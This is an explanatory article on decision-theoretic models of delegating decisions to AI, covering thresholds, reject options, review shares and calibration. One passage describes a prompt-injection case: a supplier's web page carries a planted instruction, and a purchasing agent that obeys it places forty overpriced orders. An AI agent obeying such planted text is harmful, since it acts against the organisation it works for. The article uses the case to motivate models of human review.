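# Formal models of when humans should delegate decisions to AI systems

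## What a model of delegation contains

A formal model of delegation gives the mathematical conditions under which a person does better to hand a decision to an AI system than to make it themselves. The decision may be small, such as whether an email calls for a calendar entry, or serious, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Models of both kinds of decision have nearly the same parts.

The *delegator* is the person or organisation that decides whether to hand a decision to the AI. *Delegation* means letting the AI's decision take effect without the human first making that decision. If a bank's software refuses a loan and sends the applicant the refusal letter, the bank has delegated that decision, even if a manager reads the file a week later. *Deferral* means passing a case from the AI to a human.

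Engineers studied when to delegate to machines long before AI agents existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed eleven statements about what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, and designers have used the list ever since. Sheridan and Verplank later devised a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the levels of autonomy that researchers now propose for AI agents back to that scale. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman compared humans and machines by expected value. In pattern recognition, Chow studied programs that may decline to classify an input, and the trade-off between their errors and their refusals. Chow's work is still cited in papers on learning to defer, where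 refused cases go to a human expert, such as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026). Models of delegation to AI agents, which act through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, need both traditions, because one agent may act, hold back or ask a person many times within a single task.

### States, choices and payoffs

Decision theorists describe a choice by its states, actions and outcomes. A state is a fact outside the chooser's control, an action is something the chooser can do, and an outcome is what an action leads to in a given state. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) takes this scheme from Leonard Savage. Its example of a state is whether the AI will hallucinate, which means produce something false that looks sound. A delegator who knew the state in advance would hand over exactly the cases the AI gets right.

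The person deciding whether to delegate does not know the true state, so the model assigns a probability to each state and a payoff to each outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out how to choose when the odds are known, as in a lottery. Savage extended the method to a person's own degrees of belief. Models of delegation usually need Savage's extension, because nobody can look up the odds that an AI system will get a particular case wrong.

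Most of the models give the delegator some or all of four options: decide herself, delegate, delegate and check the result, or take advice and then decide. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, represent the first three with two numbers between 0 and 1: the probability *d* that a worker gives the task to the AI, and the effort *s* that the worker then spends on checking. A worker with *d* = 0 does every task without the AI. A worker with *d* = 1 and *s* = 0 accepts the AI's output unchecked, and one with *d* = 1 and positive *s* looks for errors and redoes the task if they find one.

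Advice differs from delegation in how much control the user keeps, a distinction that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws between AI systems that advise people and systems that act for them. The distinction can blur in practice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, yet more than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A model that assumes a human with advice has the same error rate as a human working alone could therefore be badly wrong. The trial cannot settle how wrong, because it offered only defensible options and did not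 test whether the specialists would also have followed the agent into a mistake.

Some authors cut the list of choices finer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five roles for the user:

- an operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help;
- a collaborator plans and works alongside it;
- a consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads;
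- an approver steps in only when the agent needs a green light for a risky step;
- an observer just monitors.

Delegation models depend on treating an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. The models use capability as an input, mostly as the probability that the agent is right, to calculate how much autonomy it should have.

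### Expected value, threshold, policy

To compare actions, a model computes the *expected value* of each: the average payoff, with every outcome weighted by its probability. Huang and colleagues illustrate their results with a worker who succeeds 75% of the time and an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units of effort, that the AI's work is free, and that nobody checks it. Then:

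Decide oneself: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0

Delegate: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

The worker does better by delegating, even though the AI makes more mistakes than she does, because delegating saves her the *human cost* of 2.5. The human cost is the time, effort or money spent when a human decides, checks or takes over. The *error cost* is the loss from a wrong decision, measured in the same units. It is 14 here, because a failure means the worker misses a gain of 8 and loses 6. Many models count a right decision as zero and a wrong one as minus the error cost. This lowers the expected payoff of both options by 8, so the gap between them stays at 1.1.

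If everything else stayed the same, the two lines would be equal if the AI succeeded about 57% of the time. This success rate is the *delegation threshold*, and the AI should get the case if its probability of being right is higher.

A *policy* is a rule that says, for every situation, who decides. "Give the AI every case in which it is more than 57% likely to be right, and keep the rest" is a policy, and so is "give it everything". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, choose a policy when they decide whether to approve each action by hand or switch on automatic approval for all of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. When an algorithm searches for a good policy by trial and error, it tries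 to maximise a number called the *reward*. In delegation models, the reward is the same quantity as in the two lines above, the value of outcomes minus human costs, usually added up over many decisions.

### The AI can make the comparison too

Either the delegator or the AI can work out who should decide a case, and with the same probabilities and payoffs they will reach the same answer. Models of deferral, in which the AI leaves some cases to a human, therefore belong with models of delegation, though researchers often present them as a separate subject.

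*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early example, LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The unknown state is the user's goal. The user either has the goal or lacks it, and the program either acts or does not, so there are four outcomes, each with a value between 0 and 1. Acting has the higher expected value when the probability is above a threshold, *p\**, and below it the program should leave the user alone. LookOut could also ask the user first. Only the program made these calculations, but they determined how work was divided between it and the user.

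Current agents also stop to ask questions, though without an explicit formula of this kind. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but cautioned that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Counting pauses is not enough to determine whether it is, because one would also need to know how much each interruption burdened the user and what error it prevented.

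### Where the models differ

The worker in the example faced one task with measured success rates. In many models, the delegator has to commit before she knows which cases will come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes being willing to delegate any decision to an AI from delegating only decisions of a particular type. The first requires near-perfect agreement in values, but for a limited type of decision, an AI with somewhat different values can still be the better choice if it is accurate enough.

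Error rates may also be unknown, or known only roughly. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the AI's expected error varies from task to task, and a user who knows it should delegate whenever it is at or below a fixed tolerance. A user who has only an estimate can be more cautious and delegate only when the upper end of the plausible range is within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 and the best estimate of the error is 4, but the range runs up to 6, the cautious user keeps the task, though she would delegate it if she knew the error was 4. Caution also limits what she learns about the AI, because that depends on what she has already delegated.

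One delegation decision can affect the next, and models differ on whether they allow for this. Huang and colleagues use a static model that treats each task separately. Hila has users change their strategy as they see the AI succeed or fail, so the strategy they end up with depends on their history with the AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models an organisation that keeps reallocating authority between the AI's recommendations and a reference process it has validated independently. Decisions can also be linked within a single task. A driver who takes the wheel back from an automated car needs a few seconds to reorient, so a model of that handover has to include a *switching cost*, the loss from moving control between human and AI in either direction.

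Finally, the parties may want different things. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people sensibly hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence is worth more than the conflict of interest costs. The conflict can also be between a worker and an institution, as in Huang and colleagues' model, where the worker chooses whether to delegate but the institution lives with the results. In their illustration, the institution gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and subtracts only 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. Under the earlier example's assumptions, work by hand is then worth 6.75 to the institution and unchecked delegation 4.9. Unchecked delegation is better for the institution only if the AI is right more than about 72% of the time, but it is better for the worker above 57%. The AI is right 65% of the time, so the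 worker rationally delegates and the institution is worse off.

### Turning a task into numbers

A formal model of delegation needs someone to supply the numbers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on whether and how to delegate it: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. The paper describes these in words, so a modeller has to translate each into a probability, a payoff, a cost or a limit on the available actions before using it in a calculation.

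Criticality, the severity of the consequences if the task goes wrong, is the model's error cost. Complexity and uncertainty lower the chance of a right answer, possibly by different amounts for the human and the AI, so the model needs a separate estimate of that chance for each. Duration, cost and resource requirements go into the price of the AI's work, which the example above set at zero. Constraints limit which actions are available. A law that requires a doctor's signature, for example, rules out plain delegation, whatever its expected value.

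An error causes the delegator a smaller loss on average when it can be undone. Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 1,000 if it stands and 50 if someone undoes it in time, which happens for nine errors in ten. The average loss per error is then 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145. If the action were irreversible, like sending an email to a customer, each error would cause the full loss of 1,000. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to labels that Claude itself assigned. That is reassuring about the typical action, but total risk could still be high because a few very harmful errors can outweigh many minor ones.

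To represent verifiability, a model needs the cost of a check and the chance that the check finds an error. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a delegator can accept without trusting whoever produced them, with open-ended research, where oversight is slow and expensive. They add that monitoring a high-stakes task can cost so much that a human becomes the cheaper option. They also describe a "complexity floor": for a short, low-stakes task with a predictable result, negotiating, specifying and verifying may cost more than the task is worth, so it makes sense to skip these steps.

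Contextuality and subjectivity are harder to translate into a formal model. Delegating a task that requires a lot of private information exposes that information even when the AI's answer is right, so the model has to include this loss in the payoffs for both success and failure. If the task is to design a compelling logo, the probability that the AI is right is undefined until the modeler specifies whose taste counts.

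*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) surveyed people about 100 tasks in terms of motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust correlated most strongly with how much of a task they wanted to give to an AI. The two-line comparison also has no separate entry for trust, which presumably includes both the delegator's estimate that the AI will be right and a belief about whose interests it serves. A formal model has to represent these separately, because making an AI more accurate doesn't correct its aims if they are wrong.

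*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) assigns a severity score to each action an agent might take. The agent may act alone only if the action is likely enough to be properly authorised, given what the user meant, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. The probability required depends on the severity score. For example, drafting a reply might require 80% and deleting a database 99.9%, though the definition contains no such figures. It requires only that the threshold never fall as severity rises, so it doesn't specify how high the threshold should be for a given error cost and human cost.

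## Deriving the threshold from expected value

The 57% threshold in the worker's example comes from a general rule with four inputs: how often the AI is right, how often the human is wrong, what an error costs and what the human's time costs.

### Two losses and the point where they meet

We write *p* for the probability that the AI decides a case correctly, *e* for the probability that the human decides it incorrectly, *L* for the loss from an error, and *c* for the cost of having the human decide the case. A correct decision has a value of zero. We assume for now that using the AI costs nothing, that its errors cause the same loss as human errors, and that nobody checks its answers.

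If the AI decides, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the human decides, the delegator pays c for certain and loses L with probability e, so the expected loss is c + eL. Delegating is better when

(1 − p)L < c + eL

Dividing by L gives 1 − p < e + c/L, and solving for p gives

p > p\* = 1 − e − c/L

The threshold p\* is the human's accuracy, 1 − e, minus the human cost divided by the error cost. For the worker, it is 1 − 0.25 − 2.5/14 = 0.57.

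In an invented example, a hospital coder reads the record of a patient's stay and assigns the standard diagnosis codes used for billing. The coder's time costs $12 per record, the coder gets 5% of records wrong, and each error costs the hospital $60 in rework. The average cost per record is therefore 12 + 0.05 × 60 = $15. If the AI handles the record instead and has probability p of being right, the average cost is (1 − p) × 60, which is also $15 when p = 0.75. If the AI is 90% likely to be right, delegating costs $6 and saves $9. If it is 60% likely to be right, delegating costs $24, which is $9 more than using the coder.

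Spending $12 to avoid a $60 loss is worthwhile only if it makes the loss at least 20 percentage points less likely. The coder is right 95% of the time, so the threshold for the AI's accuracy is 20 points lower, at 75%.

If coders err on 20% of records, the threshold falls to 0.60. If they err on 5% but an error costs $600, it rises to 0.93. With the human cost held at $12, the thresholds are:

| Error cost | Coder wrong on 5% of records | Coder wrong on 20% of records |
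|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| $60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| $600 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| $6,000 | 0.948 | 0.798 |

As the error cost grows, the coder's time matters less and the threshold approaches the coder's accuracy, but never passes it. If an error costs only $12, the threshold is −0.05. Using the coder then costs more than a guaranteed error, so the record isn't worth a coder's time however inaccurate the AI is.

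Two of the assumptions are easy to drop. If the AI charges $3 per record, delegation saves only $9 of human cost, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80. If the AI is free but its errors cost more than human ones, say $100 because they are harder to trace, the threshold is 1 − 15/100 = 0.85. A hospital that requires the AI to outperform its coders by reaching 99% accuracy is acting as if an AI error costs $1,500, or 25 times as much as a coder's error. The hospital would need a reason for this, such as a risk that the AI repeats one mistake across hundreds of records before anyone notices.

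The threshold applies to each case separately, and applying it to the AI's average accuracy can be expensive. Suppose the AI is 95% likely to be right on 70 of 100 records and 60% likely on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 84.5%, which is above the 0.75 threshold, so a manager who looks only at the average will delegate all 100. The expected cost is $930, compared with $1,500 if the coder does them all. Delegating only the 70 reduces the expected cost to $660.

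### Chow's rule

Chow had derived the threshold for a simpler situation by 1970. A pattern-recognition program assigns each input to one of several classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, or rejects it. In Chow's cost model, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises, an error has one cost and a rejection has another, and the program should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. With L for an error and c for a rejection, the program should answer when (1 − p)L < c, or

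p > 1 − c/L

This is the delegation threshold with e = 0, because Chow's formula includes a penalty for passing the case to a human but none for the human's errors.

For the hospital, setting e to zero raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80. A record on which the AI is 78% likely to be right would then go to the coder at an expected cost of $15, although the expected cost of leaving it to the AI is $13.20. If the coder's error rate is the same on every record, setting the cost of a rejection at $15 instead of $12 brings the threshold under Chow's rule back to 0.75.

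Chow's rule is optimal in the sense that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer cases. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 makes the program reject another 2% of records. Each of those records had a 19% to 20% chance of error, so errors fall by about 0.195 × 2%, or 0.39% of all records. Adding up such steps gives the whole trade-off between errors and rejections, without anyone looking up the right codes.

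The calculation works only if the program's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, if the program's stated probabilities were ten points too high for heart conditions only, the hospital could require 0.85 for those conditions and keep 0.75 for the rest.

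### Misses and false alarms

In the hospital example, all mistakes are equally bad. In failure detection, missing a real failure is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion, from *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), therefore uses separate miss and false-alarm rates for the human and for the automation. It also includes the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of failure, which is the chance of a failure before anyone has looked.

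The comparison follows from those inputs. Let *f* be the prior probability of failure, *m* the miss rate, *q* the false-alarm rate, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, with correct responses counted as zero. The expected loss per check, for either party, is

f × m × M + (1 − f) × q × F

If *m* and *q* are the human's rates and *m′* and *q′* the automation's, the automation is the better choice when

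f × M × (m − m′) > (1 − f) × F × (q′ − q)

The left side is what the automation saves by missing fewer failures, and the right side is what it wastes on extra false alarms.

Suppose either a human or an automated system can monitor a cooling pump. The human misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The automated system misses 2% and raises a false alarm on 8%. A miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm $20. If the pump has failed on 1% of checks, the expected loss per check is $1.40 with the human and $1.78 with the automated system. If it has failed on 5%, the expected loss is $5.38 with the human and $2.52 with the automated system. The expected losses are equal when the prior probability of failure is about 1.5%.

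The human is right on about 98% of checks and the automation on about 92%, whether failures are rare or common. A delegator who compared overall accuracy would choose the human in both cases, which would more than double the expected loss at a prior of 5%. The pump example also leaves out the cost of the human's time. At a prior of 1%, the human's advantage disappears if each human check costs more than about 39 cents.

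When failures are rare, most alarms are false. At a prior of 1%, about 89% of the automation's alarms would be false. This hardly matters if the automation shuts down the pump itself, since the formula already includes the loss from false alarms. If it alerts a person instead, the person may stop paying attention, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls the cry-wolf effect. The paper cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed in 1985 that a human with an alarm may do better than a human alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. The team's miss rate can therefore be much higher than the alarm's. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* explains that researchers measure human–machine teams on the same outcomes as either party alone, so a delegator can compare the team as another candidate, using the team's own measured rates.

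### Acting, asking or doing nothing

When the hospital's AI does not decide a record, the coder does, at the same expected cost of $15 whether or not the AI would have been right. LookOut, the email program, had no coder to fall back on. The value of doing nothing therefore depended on whether the user wanted a meeting, and solving Horvitz's equations for the threshold gives

p\* = cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + benefit of a wanted action)

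The loss from a needless action is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the user lacks the goal, and the gain from a wanted action is how much better acting is when the user has the goal. p\* is the probability that the user has the goal.

Suppose that acting has a payoff of 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0.1 if not, and that doing nothing has a payoff of 0.4 if the user wants it and 1 if not. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains 0.6 if the user wants the appointment and loses 0.9 if not, so the threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60. The hospital's threshold fits the same formula. Delegating a record costs 60 − 15 = $45 more than giving it to the coder if the AI gets it wrong and saves $15 if the AI gets it right, so the threshold is 45/(45 + 15) = 0.75.

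Asking the user, LookOut's third option, is usually worth less than acting straight away if the user has the goal, and more than acting if the user does not. Suppose asking is worth 0.9 if the user has the goal and 0.7 if not. Applying the same formula to doing nothing versus asking, and then to asking versus acting, gives two thresholds. The program should do nothing when the probability of the goal is below 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, act when it is above 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, and ask in between. At a probability of 0.60, where acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.64, asking is worth 0.82. If questions annoyed the user so much that asking was worth less than 0.64 at that point, the program should never ask.

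The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and less bad on a large screen, where a calendar window covers less. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help. If hurrying lowered the value of wrongly doing nothing from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold between acting and not acting would fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

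LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies some set of values. Suppose a program can't ask first, and its user lets it act only when the probability that the action is wanted is above 90%. That user is treating the harm of a needless action as nine times the benefit of a wanted one. Working backwards like this is a quick way to check whether a threshold picked by feel is reasonable.

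### Where one fixed threshold fails

A single threshold is correct only if e and c/L are the same for every case. Suppose that 90 of the hospital's records have an error cost of $60 and 10 have an error cost of $600, and that the AI is 85% likely to be right on each. The average error cost is $114, which gives a threshold of 0.845, so the hospital delegates all 100 records. Its expected loss is $1,710, more than half of which comes from the 10 records with the higher error cost. With a separate threshold for each group, the hospital delegates only the 90 records with the lower error cost, and its expected loss falls to $1,230.

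The human's error rate also varies, often for the same reasons as the AI's. In a batch of badly scanned records, the AI might be right on only 70%, so a fixed threshold of 0.75 sends them to the coder. But the coder can't read them well either and gets 30% wrong. The coder's expected loss is $12 + 0.30 × $60 = $30 per record, and the AI's is $18. The correct threshold for this batch is 0.50, and using the fixed one adds $12 to the expected loss on each record.

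A safer version of the rule is that the human should delegate if their accuracy exceeds the AI's by less than c/L, which is 20 percentage points for the hospital. On the bad scans, both are right 70% of the time, so there is no gap. A low p is a reason to involve a human only if the human does better on those same cases, and a system that estimates only p cannot determine this.

A person's error rate e can change over a day, even on one kind of case. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that deciding "who does what" once, at the design stage, is not enough, because operators who get tired or come under time pressure may lose the advantage that was the reason for giving them the task. If the coder's error rate rises from 5% in the morning to 15% by evening, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. But people may not delegate more on their own as they tire. Inagaki cites a 1993 experiment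 by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which people tired from handling several tasks at once were less likely to turn on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

### Thresholds that rise with severity

If error costs vary widely, the threshold has to be a function of the error cost. The severity rule in *Toward a Science of Intent* has this form. An action *a* with severity *R(a)* lies inside the agent's "delegation envelope", and needs no approval, when

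Pr(the action is properly authorised) ≥ α(R(a))

where α is the required probability. If L measures severity, the formula 1 − e − c/L meets the paper's one condition on α, that it never fall as severity rises, and can supply the missing numbers. L is now the loss from an unauthorised action, c the cost of asking someone for approval, and e the chance that this person makes the wrong call.

Suppose that an approval costs $2 of someone's time, that the approver is wrong 2% of the time, and that an unwanted draft email costs $10. The agent may write the draft if it is at least 78% likely to have authority. If wrongly deleting a database would cost $100,000 and a more careful approval costs $20, the required probability is just under 98%. It would stay below 98% however large the loss, because the human who would otherwise decide is wrong 2% of the time. A requirement of 99.9% therefore makes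 sense only if the approver errs less than once in a thousand cases, or if an agent's unauthorised deletion is worse than one that a human wrongly approved.

Authorisation is demanding because its four parts (meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional rules) must all hold. If each has a 95% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 81%. Raising that to 98% requires a chance of about 99.5% for each part. An action can also be correct and still fall outside the envelope, for example when an agent finds the best flight by using an out-of-date travel policy.

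An organisation may write hard limits instead of estimating probabilities. In the paper's example, an agent that rebooks business trips may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class is unchanged and the fare rises by no more than 200. It escalates international trips and larger increases to a person. These limits approximate the severity rule, using destination and fare as proxies for L. They are easier to audit than a probability, but they make the agent treat a confusing request for a cheap domestic flight the same as a clear one.

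Setting a threshold for each action can still go wrong when actions combine. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives the example of a user who is allowed to draft a payment instruction and to approve payments, but not to do both in the same workflow. Errors also accumulate when one agent passes a task to another. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume that each handover loses 3% of what the user intended. Five agents in a row then lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. If intact intent counts as a right answer, each handover alone would pass the hospital's threshold of 0.75, and so would the chain of five, but the chain of ten would just miss it.

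### When the best answer is a share of actions

So far, two cases with the same numbers have always gone to the same party. This changes if unreviewed errors lead to further errors. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

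Their model gives the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that the agent takes without human review, from 0 to 1, and *c_r* is the cost of reviewing one action. The expected harm from one unreviewed action is *h* when humans review almost all other actions. *β* measures how strongly errors spread, so the harm per unreviewed action rises from *h* towards *h*(1 + *β*) as *a* grows.

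To find the cheapest share, set the slope of T to zero. This gives −c_r + h + 2βha = 0, and so

a\* = (c_r − h)/(2βh)

The factor of 2 appears because leaving one more action unreviewed adds harm in two ways. The action has its own expected harm, h(1 + βa), and it raises the expected harm of the other unreviewed actions by a total of hβa. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is the one at which the sum, h(1 + 2βa), equals the cost of a review.

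The formula holds only if β is positive and h lies between c_r/(1 + 2β) and c_r. The best policy is to review everything if h is above that range and nothing if h is below it. If errors do not spread, β is zero, and the best policy is to review everything when h is above c_r and nothing when it is below. This is Chow's rule again, because h is the AI's error probability times the error cost.

Suppose the hospital's coder now reviews the AI's codes at $12 each, an error still costs $60, and β is 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use in their illustrations. The hospital should review everything if the AI is right less than 80% of the time and nothing if it is right more than 95% of the time. If the AI is right 94% of the time, h is $3.60 and the best share to leave unreviewed is 8.4/10.8, or 78%. Darapaneni and colleagues also give 78% for a low-stakes agent, whose harm they describe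 as a third of the review cost. That figure fits a ratio of harm to review cost of 0.3, the same as in this example, whereas an exact third would give 67%. For an agent whose harm is 80% of the review cost, the best share to leave unreviewed is 8%.

In these examples, most of the savings come from avoiding the worse extreme, and finding the exact best share adds little. At 94% accuracy, the hospital pays $12 per record if it reviews everything, $9 if it reviews nothing and $8.73 at the best share. With harm at 80% of the review cost, the best share costs $11.90, ten cents less than reviewing everything, while reviewing nothing costs $24.

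The model also treats all actions as alike, so it gives the number to review but not which ones. The case-by-case threshold can help choose them by ranking the actions with the largest expected loss first. The model also assumes that a review removes all the harm, which is optimistic. Darapaneni and colleagues add limits from outside the formula. Where the law requires a human decision, the unreviewed share must be zero whatever the costs. They read the EU's data protection rules as requiring this for decisions with legal effects on a person. An organisation with too few reviewers, meanwhile, may have to accept a higher unreviewed share than it would like. The result is a separate share for each class of action.

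Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured h or β in a working deployment. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week, mark each as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful, and estimate the two numbers from the log. But if the share of unreviewed actions, a, stayed constant that week, the log would give only the average harm per unreviewed action, h(1 + βa), and many pairs of h and β would fit that figure. The organisation would have to run the agent at two different shares. If the average harm was $4.68 with 20% of actions unreviewed and $7.92 with 80% unreviewed, then h would be $3.60 and β would be 1.5.

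## Estimating how likely the AI is to be right

Under the delegation threshold, the hospital hands a record to the AI when the AI is more than 75% likely to code it correctly. To apply the rule, the hospital needs that probability for each record before anyone knows the right codes.

### Where the probability comes from

A classifier is a program that picks one label from a fixed list, and most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 for every label. The score of the chosen label can serve as *p*. Some companies now offer language models that work this way. These are called decision models, and they return a probability for each option instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) tested five of them on spotting errors in AI-written answers. Their probabilities were too high on average, though less so than those of OpenAI's GPT-6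 models. The decision models' probabilities were also only moderately good at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

The hospital can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works even when users can't access the model's internal probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be more reliable than those probabilities.

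A third option is to give the model the same record ten times. If eight of the ten answers agree, the hospital can take 0.80 as its estimate. This costs ten times as much, and it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that misreads an abbreviation the same way every time would give the same wrong answer ten times, and the estimate would be 1.00.

Finally, the hospital can look up how often the AI was right on similar records. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026) combine this with stated confidence by sorting a model's answers into confidence groups and having humans check a random sample from each. The confidence figures only have to sort the answers, so it doesn't matter if they are too high. With 200 checked answers, the method estimated GPT-5.5's overall accuracy with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. A delegator needs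 the accuracy of each group separately, which takes more checking. If the AI is right on 70% of the records in one group, a sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.6 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 70% from the 75% threshold.

### Calibration

Confidence is *calibrated* if it agrees with the actual share of right answers. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the usual definition: among all answers with stated confidence *p*, a share *p* must be correct. A common measure of the departure from this is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

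ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained:

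| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The weighted average of the five gaps is 0.513. The model solved nine conjectures, but its stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

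The probabilities were still useful for deciding which conjectures to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. But a mathematician who delegated those 17 on the strength of their ratings would have expected at least 12 solutions and received 4.

The design probably exaggerates the problem, because selecting tasks that a model rates as solvable favors those where it overestimates its chance of success. But a delegation threshold has a similar effect, because it selects the cases with the highest stated confidence.

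If the hospital has enough checked records, it can recalibrate the AI by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that this correction cannot improve the ranking of answers by confidence if higher stated confidence always maps to a higher corrected value. One model in Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B, answered 89% of school science questions correctly, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibration could make this model's average confidence match its accuracy without helping anyone find the 11% of answers that were wrong.

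### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose the hospital's AI outputs a confidence of 0.80 on a group of records but is right on only 70% of them. That is above the 0.75 threshold, so the hospital delegates and expects to lose 0.20 × 60 = $12 per record. It actually loses 0.30 × 60 = $18, compared with $15 if the coder had done the work. Underconfidence also loses money. If the AI outputs a confidence of 0.70 but is right 85% of the time, the coder handles the records at $15 each when the AI would have cost $9.

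Miscalibration changes the decision only when the reported probability and the true one are on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra loss per case is then

L × |true probability − p\*|

which is 60 × 0.05 = $3 in the first example and 60 × 0.10 = $6 in the second. An AI that reports 0.95 and is right 85% of the time is also off by ten points, but this costs the hospital nothing, because delegating is correct at either figure. ECE treats this gap the same as the one that cost $3. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, therefore also score decision models by the cost of the decisions that their probabilities lead to.

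An AI can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for deciding which cases to delegate. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model achieves this by reporting its average accuracy every time. If the AI reported 84.5% for every record in the earlier batch of 100, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the hospital could not tell the 70 records it should delegate from the 30 it should give to the coder.

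A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Wang and colleagues found that three small open models mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, whether the answer was right or wrong. They then trained one of the models with a reward for accurate confidence. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

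### How well current models predict their errors

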